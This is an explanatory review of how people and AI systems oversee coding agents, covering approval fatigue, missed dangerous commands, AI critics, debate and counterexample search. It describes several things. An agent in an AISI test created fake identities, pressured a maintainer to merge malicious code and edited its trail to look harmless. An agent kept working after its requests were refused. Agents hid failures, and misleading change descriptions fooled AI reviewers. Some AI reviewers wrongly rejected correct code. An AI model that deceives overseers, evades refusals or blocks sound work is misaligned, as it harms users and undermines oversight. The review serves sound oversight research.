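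Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well early and late in a session. Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for people's tendency to pay less attention after many approvals. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because even the early testers approved the command about 83% of the time. A single dangerous command among many harmless ones is also the kind of rare target that people miss in visual searches.

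The decline may be partly due to differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who skim get through more prompts, so the second group may have included more of them.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. It is unclear how much they knew about shell commands, since the announcement's text calls them professional testers and Anthropic's chart calls them paid developers. People also don't always agree about what is dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level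 expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, a tester's approval would lower the odds that a command was dangerous by 11%. After 50 prompts, an approval would lower the odds by 2%, so the developer would learn almost nothing from it.

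### Prompts and plans at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if harmful commands were rare, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Many Claude Code users avoid its approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

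Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two modes themselves, so part of this difference may come from differences in the users and their tasks.

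Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, but plans may just need changing more often. The figure also doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans, because nobody planted bad plans to see whether users would notice them.

Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command, because rejecting a draft is a normal step in planning, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers drafted plans with their agents and questioned and refined them over several rounds, because they found it easier to settle the design first than to change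 the code later.

The two decisions also require different knowledge. A developer can compare a plan with what she wants, which she knows better than anyone. To judge a command, she may have to imagine circumstances in which it would do harm. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
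|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The three most common reasons all concern whether the agent is doing what the developer wants. Agents may misunderstand tasks more often than they propose dangerous commands, so the survey can't show which problems developers are better at noticing.

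A developer who works carefully on the plan can still miss a bad command, because a plan to "clear the build folder" looks fine whether or not the variable in the eventual command is empty. Yet several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

People seem able to catch many actions that go beyond a task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

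The group with rules stopped about 40% of overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", which sent the decision back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

These figures imply that the people who judged every action stopped about 60% of the overreach, slightly more than the automated reviewer. This result is very different from Anthropic's, but more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, and the participants had only 18 decisions to make.

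### A game full of threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of a browser game that Wauters created. Players had limited time to approve or deny an agent's shell commands, and knew that some were threats. Threats were common, at about 34% of the commands, and the average player caught about two thirds of them.

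Players caught some kinds of threat much more reliably than others:

| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reading what the task doesn't need | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

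Players most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which runs the script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed it just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players still approved the command. They missed three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code. The players may not have read the script, or may have read it without seeing what it did.

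Players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes a folder of build output, 45% of the time. They blocked a command that points a project to an internal package server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most 20% of safe commands.

Whether some commands are safe to approve depends on the user's machine. Players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays the user's shell settings, 45.9% of the time. The command can leak passwords, but only some developers keep them in that file.

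It would be easy to conclude that people catch 14% of dangerous commands when they approve and 66% when they hunt, but the game and Anthropic's experiment differ in too many ways:

| | Anthropic's testers | Players of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About a third of all commands |
| Warning | Didn't know what the study measured | Knew to look for threats |
| Incentive | Pay for taking part in a coding study | Points, with penalties for both kinds of mistake |
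| Selection | Recruited by a vendor | Chose to play a game about agent security |
| Length | Sometimes more than 50 prompts | About ten decisions on average |

Players only had to approve or deny each command. They never had to show how a command could do harm, so the game didn't require them to find counterexamples either.

A change of criterion alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose again that Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless commands. Under the standard model, dangerous and harmless commands then lie about 0.8 standard deviations apart on the testers' scale of evidence. If the same testers refused on much weaker evidence, they could catch 65% of the dangerous commands without getting better at telling the two kinds apart, but they would also block 35% of the harmless ones.

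Wauters doesn't report how often players blocked harmless commands overall, so we can't tell how much of their success came from recognizing dangerous commands better and how much from blocking commands more readily. At work, a reviewer who blocked 35% of harmless commands would interrupt the agent so often that she would probably soon relax her standards or turn the prompts off.

### Where a check goes wrong

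Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded step by step what people do between seeing an agent's code and accepting it, which neither earlier experiment shows. They gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The participants knew those checks covered only basic functions.

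In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the problem. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

Across all tasks, participants faced 71 silent defects and fixed 28 of them (39%). Most of the losses came early:

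| Step | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| They checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Their check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| They fixed the defect | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind.)

The biggest drop is from 65 to 40. In 23 cases, people made only a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. But when they had evidence of the defect in front of them, they recognised the defect 30 times out of 35. People in the reasoning experiments were likewise much better at using a counterexample than at finding one.

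Participants seldom knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They also spent less time on these tasks, 5.8 minutes on average compared with 10.8 when they fixed the defect.

Learning that they had made mistakes seemed to help participants. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant reported starting to suspect "a trap in the questions". But practice may explain some of the improvement.

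A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this result needs repeating. If it holds up, users of an agent that usually works well will soon go back to accepting what it does after each visible failure.

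### What developers say they do

Developers often describe themselves as more careful than these experiments suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). Some 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

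These people were working on their own projects, so they may really have been more careful than Anthropic's testers, but they can't report what they failed to notice. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code, so even careful code review can miss it.

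Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues took account of how much and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more freely. But developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review.

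Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what it asked to do. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. In an experiment, catching a dangerous action counts as a success, but at work the reviewer may also have to make sure that the agent doesn't reach the same result another way.

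*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### When approvals become training data

A mistaken approval can do further damage if developers use it to train a model. Many language models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, the method rewards the model for giving them.

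In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary training can make models better at convincing people without making them better at their tasks. They trained models on human feedback, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. People accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The models were much weaker than today's, and people judged answers rather than actions.

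*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, developers count the approvals as successes, and training makes the agent produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans. Reviewing these takes even less thought, so users' judgement gets worse. This can happen without any developer intending it, if approval is treated as evidence of careful checking.

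Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as an argument and did not measure it. They cite later research in which agents hid failures from their users, for instance by making up files or unsupported results. This research shows that agents can mislead their users, but not that they learned to do so from training on careless approvals. Developers have begun to rely more on feedback from other AI models, which could weaken the loop, although Mitchell and colleagues point out that it also makes human feedback less useful as a corrective.

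They claim more broadly that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some indirect support. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So programming skill seems to matter, and people who lose it by delegating their work would probably become worse reviewers. But the experiment didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether delegating erodes that skill.

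Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines, because a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The finding that experience with agents didn't help is consistent with their view, but it comes from only 36 people.

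### A maintainer who refused

People sometimes stop a dangerous action, even when an agent is trying to deceive them. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case from July 2026. AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally prevent misuse.

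In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

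One success isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, but the maintainer's situation differed from that of Anthropic's testers in ways that may have helped. The proposal came from a stranger, and open-source maintainers have good reason to distrust code from people they don't know. The project was also real, and the maintainer wasn't supervising an agent that had just asked permission for 50 harmless commands.

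Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on research tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, their July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, they concluded that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control over it, and intervening in time. These requirements help describe how approval situations differ. The maintainer could read the proposed code and keep it out of the project, while someone who sees only `npm run analyze` may have the power to refuse it but not know what the script does.

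Passi and Singh warn that users who lack these conditions can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent. Users face this risk whenever a company cites their click as proof that a person was in control. Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command, but 86% approved it, and they can't all have been unusually careless.

AISI doesn't treat the maintainer's refusal as a reason to rely on reviewers. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI discovered the incident only because its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems, up to three days after the agents' unauthorised activity began.

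## Can AI systems do the searching while people check what they find?

People tend to recognise a failure when shown the evidence, but they are much worse at finding that evidence themselves. A machine could therefore do the searching, and a person or another program could check any counterexample it finds. In November 2026, this division of labour settled a geometry question that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer.

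### A counterexample nobody can write down

A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the fewest edges needed to travel between the two corners that are furthest apart, which is three for a cube. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. It might grow as their square, for example, but not exponentially. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard technique for optimisation problems, because the textbook form of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges.

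In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online project in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that she believes the result without having looked at the proof. She didn't have to trust the AI, because Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had certified it.

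The witness here is an argument, checked in Lean, that counterexamples exist, rather than a counterexample itself. Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample has 10^(10^19) dimensions. That number has ten billion billion digits, so nobody could write down even one corner of the shape.

Other AI-found counterexamples are small enough to hold in one's head. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on social media that Anthropic's Claude Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. The conjecture is about functions built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says, the function never sends two points to the same place. Alpöge's post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical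 Idea* reproduces, gave a function that turns three numbers x, y and z into three new ones:

```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Anyone can check by hand that (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both become (0, 2, 0). The determinant is −2 everywhere, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Confirming that takes more algebra but is routine for software.

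Sometimes the checking takes experts. An AI system from OpenAI generated a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, presents a shortened version that people have verified.

These successes don't show how often an AI search finds a counterexample when there is one. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing time the disproof took, what it asked the model to do, or how much people guided it. The missing details don't affect the disproof, but if the same model had found no counterexample, nobody could have judged without them how strongly that supported the conjecture.

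Mathematics is also unusual in that a machine can supply checkable evidence that a statement is true or that it is false. OpenAI's release the same day included a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which Kalai had tackled in a second online project. People who supervise coding agents seldom have a precise statement to prove or refute, so the agent's search is harder to check, and how well it searches matters more.

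### Do models test their ideas as people do?

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the 2-4-6 task to eleven language models. Three models are counted twice because they ran both with and without written reasoning before each answer. Each model saw three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. It then had 45 turns, and on each turn it stated its current guess at the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted.

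The models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their guess, as Wason's students had. With standard instructions, every model made fewer tests that contradicted its guess than tests that agreed with it. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that had helped people: thinking in opposites, and looking for two rules called Dax and Med. They report that success rose from 42% to 56% on average. By the figures in their own results table, that describes only the six models that reasoned first:

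| Instructions | Average success, six models that reasoned first | Average success, five that answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Find two rules | 57% | 13% |

The other five did worse on average with the two-rule version. Keeping track of two rules without working anything out in writing may have been too hard for them, though the experiment didn't test that.

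Reasoning also helped in some way that had little to do with testing habits. Qwen3-32B succeeded 41% of the time with reasoning and 33% without, even though it made fewer contradicting tests for each agreeing one when reasoning (0.14, compared with 0.50 without). The scoring was also generous, because a model succeeded if it stated the right rule on any turn, even if it later dropped that rule, whereas a reviewer has to know when she has found the answer.

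Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. In one of their games, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, and has to discover that the rule is "animals". If its hypothesis is "vertebrates", every vertebrate it tests will fit the rule. It has to test an animal that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect, to find that the rule is broader.

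They ran 100 such games with twelve models. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75%, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Models without extended reasoning won 33% to 41% of their games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive. Two small reasoning models won only 12% and 21%, so reasoning did not guarantee success. Negative tests were strongly linked to winning, but the games were built to produce that link, since nearly every starting hypothesis was too narrow, as in Wason's task. A model that had learned always to test outside its hypothesis would do well in these games but might do badly where the hypothesis was too broad.

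Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark of counterexample writing, is out of date in the same way, but its design is still instructive. The benchmark used 324 wrong programs from recent programming contests. The model received a problem and a wrong solution, and had to write code that printed an input on which the solution would fail. A computer then ran the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compared the outputs, so nobody had to judge the model's reasoning.

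The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for about 9% of the programs, and showing it a correct solution hardly helped. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could have solved 48% of the problems from scratch. Contrary to the popular view, finding the flaw in someone else's nearly correct program seemed harder for it than writing a correct one.

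Part of the gap comes from how Sinha and colleagues chose the programs. They preferred wrong programs that had already passed many tests, and discarded the 14% that a minute of random inputs could break. This left the failures that are hardest to find by chance. A year and a half later another model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, so the 9% is little evidence about the best systems now. But the benchmark does show that a system can be good at solving problems without being equally good at breaking solutions, so a developer who wants an AI to look for failures should measure that skill directly.

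### The wording of the request

A model that reviews code can also give different verdicts on the same code depending on how someone asks. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs, each with a description of what it should do, and asked whether the program met the description. Half of the programs were correct and half had a known bug. The models couldn't run any code. Jin and Chen used one prompt that asked for only yes or no, a second that also asked for an explanation, and a third that asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

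On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct programs when it only had to say yes or no. It wrongly rejected 96 when it also had to explain, and 120 when it had to explain and propose a fix. Over the same three prompts, the number of buggy programs it wrongly accepted fell from 4 to 0.

This looks like the shift in criterion that worried researchers who studied human searchers. Suppose a team sends GPT-4o 1,000 programs, 100 of which are faulty. With the plain question, it would flag 98 of the faulty programs and 236 of the sound ones. With the longest prompt, it would flag all 100 faulty programs, but also 659 sound ones, which is 423 more false alarms.

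The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asking one open model for an explanation sometimes made it more lenient. All five models are old by now, but the result still suggests that asking an AI to find what's wrong can make it report faults that don't exist, rather than simply making it more careful.

Neither of the longer prompts asked for a witness, however. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for more than 4,000 wrongful rejections. Almost half were claims of an error in the program's logic, often with no example that anyone could test. If the models had been required to give an input and the wrong output it would produce, running the program would have shown many of these claims to be false. Jin and Chen suggest a similar check, running both the original program and the model's "fix" on tests to see whether the original does worse.

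Reassurance pushes models the other way, toward missing problems. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested whether two small models could find four signs of poor design in code, such as overlong methods. When one prompt claimed that the code had already passed an analysis tool with no warnings, the models found at most 18% of the real problems of any type, and in three of the eight combinations of model and problem they found none. But the prompt also asked for the answer "none", so these results may reflect obedience as much as trust. A different prompt treated the user's assurance as an unverified claim and made the models list evidence before deciding. With that prompt, they found between 35% and 63%.

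Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran a cleaner and much larger experiment, with 16,572 reviews by eleven model configurations. They used pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one in which a developer had fixed it, usually by adding a missing check. Each model reviewed the functions with notes that seemed to come from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely listed the missing check as present or the added check as missing.

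False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the check and found it. Liu and Gao then repeated the comparison with seven new models and found the same asymmetry.

They interpret this as models trusting guarantees and doubting alarms. It may also happen because absence is hard to confirm. A model can refute "the check is missing" by pointing to the check, but to refute "the check is there" it has to rule out every place the check could be.

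In an early trial by Liu and Gao, a model reviewed 30 pairs of functions and classified both functions correctly in 10 pairs. When it had to work through a checklist of facts from the analysis tool, that fell to 5 or 6 pairs, because it classified more functions as safe once it had covered everything on the list. This resembles the way people overlooked the missing branches of the fault tree.

Telling the models to be suspicious of assurances didn't reliably help. The best such instruction worked on the first set of functions but not on the next. It worked better to have a separate call to the model check each note against the code, then show the reviewer which notes had failed. This recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

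An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Liu and Gao describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading descriptions of code changes and refined them until 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities got past AI reviewers in use at the time. Any AI that searches for failures in another agent's work will probably read that agent's account of what it did. Withholding the account, or having something else check it first, would be safer.

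### Diagnosing a failure and preventing one

So far the models have reviewed finished code. Someone who supervises an agent may want the AI to step in before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet knows whether something will. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared the two jobs using the same failures.

They simulated the back office of an online shop, where small AI agents paid refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. The tasks had traps in them, such as an outdated refund policy or a second customer with the same name. Because the simulation was deterministic, Canale and Soulis could return it to the exact state before any step of a failed run. In what they call the autopsy, a second model then did the following:

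1. It read the whole run and learned that it had failed, but not why.
2. It chose one step and one action to put in place of the original.
3. The simulation went back to that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue on its own, five times over.
4. For comparison, the agent also continued five times from the same step with its original action.

The score is the difference between the two success rates, so a model gets no credit for a run that the agent would have rescued anyway. Because the evidence comes from the rerun, nobody has to agree on what the "real" mistake was.

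One example shows why this is better than asking for opinions. An agent handling late deliveries failed because the customer never got a complete email. Nine of the thirteen models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The change probably looked sensible, but the agent then failed all five attempts, whereas it would have succeeded in three with the original action.

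Across 62 failures, the best of the thirteen models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, and no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. For five of the failures, no model found a fix. So even with the information that something has gone wrong, strong models find a single action that fixes it only about half the time.

In the live version, the supervising model saw the run unfold and had to decide before each irreversible action whether to let it through. It could step in once. Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failing runs:

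| Model | Gain in success rate, autopsy | Gain in success rate, live |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 points | 45.5 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 points | 35.5 points |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol was reliably worse live than in the autopsy. It stepped in on all 62 runs, so it didn't overlook the failures, but it often stepped in too early. In 40% of the runs it acted before the step it had picked out in the autopsy, and it usually told the agent to read some document instead of correcting the action at hand. The agent could then go on to make the same mistake. In the autopsy, Sol could see the whole run and also knew that the run had failed, so the experiment can't show which of these two advantages mattered.

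It also doesn't show how these supervisors would handle rare failures, because 62 of the 87 live runs were heading for failure. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in 3 of the 25 that would have succeeded. At that rate, if one run in a hundred were going to fail, about twelve of its interventions would interrupt sound work for each one that addressed a real problem. The needless interventions did almost no harm in this simulation, because the agents finished the task anyway. But if every intervention sent an alert to a person, she would soon be back in the position of the tired approver.

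Real systems usually can't undo an email or a refund, so an agent can be rerun only where someone has built a faithful copy of its environment. With such a copy, an AI can prove that an intervention works before a person has to judge it.

### Critics and debaters

Many failures can't be confirmed by running a test. If an AI writes a legal opinion or summarises a long report, a person has to judge whether it is right, and may know less about the subject than the AI does. Researchers call the search for ways to help people make these judgements *scalable oversight*.

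The simplest help AI can give is a written critique. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a similar model to critique code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some, and people working with it invented fewer than it did alone. Both results fit well with a division of labour in which a machine proposes flaws and a person discards the mistaken ones. But the models are now very old, and summaries are easy to check compared with most of what people want AI for.

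A critic may be wrong or dishonest, and a person who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the criticism either. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* to address this problem. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for convincing her. The hope is that the argument narrows to a single point that she can check.

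Suppose a judge needs to know the total of 1,024 charges on an account but has no time to add them up. Debater A gives a total, and Debater B says it is wrong.

1. A has to give subtotals for the first 512 charges and the last 512. If these don't add up to A's total, the judge sees it immediately.
2. If they do add up but the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong too. B picks that one.
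3. A splits the disputed half into two quarters, and B picks again.
4. After ten rounds, one charge is left. The judge looks it up.

If A lied about the total, B can always steer the dispute to a false entry. If A told the truth, A can answer every challenge truthfully and the last entry will be correct. The judge does ten small additions and looks up one number, and she doesn't need to know which debater is honest.

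A judge who checks a certificate from one side can settle questions in NP, where a yes answer has short evidence. Irving and colleagues showed that with ideal debaters the same judge could also settle questions in coNP, and many that theorists believe are harder than either. If one debater claims that something never fails, the opponent can win by naming an exception. When an opponent who is good at finding exceptions doesn't name one, that is some evidence that none exists.

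B's strategy works only because B knows which half is wrong. In a complicated argument, an honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and colleagues called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, and researchers disagree about how serious it is. Recchia and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a model may identify the right answer by something like pattern recognition, as when it predicts the next word in a document, and be unable to explain why it is right. Debate would then reward it for choosing an answer that is easier to defend.

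Several experiments have found that judges choose the right answer more often after a debate than after listening to a single AI. In most of them, the single AI argued for a right or wrong answer at random, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time, which is easy to beat. Real systems are usually right, so the useful comparison is between judging a debate and believing whatever such a system says.

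A judge can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. If she rejects a faulty proof because of a mistake she imagined in line 3, she is scored as correct even though she missed the real mistake in line 9. *FindTheFlaws* collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language, in which experts have marked the actual errors. Researchers can then give credit only for criticisms that identify a real flaw. When the dataset appeared in March 2025, experts still outperformed the best models on some of the material.

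### Trials with people

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) applied the harder standard in two experiments. In the smaller one, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who talked to it were right only 69% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy. Others also read an argument from the model for each answer, a very short form of debate. They scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

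The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each considered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had a list of questions, written by the same model and meant to help them test its answer.

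The list made no overall difference. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone. After hundreds of hours of checking, both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer without reading it.

Their research helped somewhat, because people moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average, they still ended up more confident in its wrong answers after research than before. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took that as a sign that it was right. One wrote that the "only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

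That reasoning has some merit, but it gives too much weight to a search that finds nothing. A quarter of GPT-4's answers were wrong. If a non-expert with 20 minutes for research exposes one in five wrong answers and never doubts a right one, then finding nothing should reduce the chance of an error only from 25% to 21%.

An influential earlier result may also owe less to critical checking than it seemed. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts, they found that on the factual questions people did best when they didn't consult the model at all, and that longer conversations went with more wrong answers. People may have answered what they knew and believed the model about the rest, a strategy that works well only while they know some things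 better than the model does.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments supports this. When the AI was better than people at a task, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone. When people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone. People are therefore useful as checkers where they know more than the AI, for instance about what they wanted done.

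The models in these trials are years old, and Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods. They know of no published trial in which any method helped human judges do better than they would with only a leading model's answer. Full debates might help judges do better than that.

Their main experiment also differs from the Hirsch case because GPT-4 only suggested questions for people to research. It didn't claim to have found a flaw or show one. Experts who examined the lists for its twelve wrong answers judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Many of those would have taken far longer than 20 minutes to research.

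## How would an oversight task be rebuilt as a search for failures, and where would that break down?

Since people use a counterexample well once they have one, a team could organise its reviews around producing counterexamples. Besides asking reviewers to look for failures, the team would have to decide what counts as a failure, who looks for it and for how long, and what happens if they find nothing.

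### Rebuilding one sign-off

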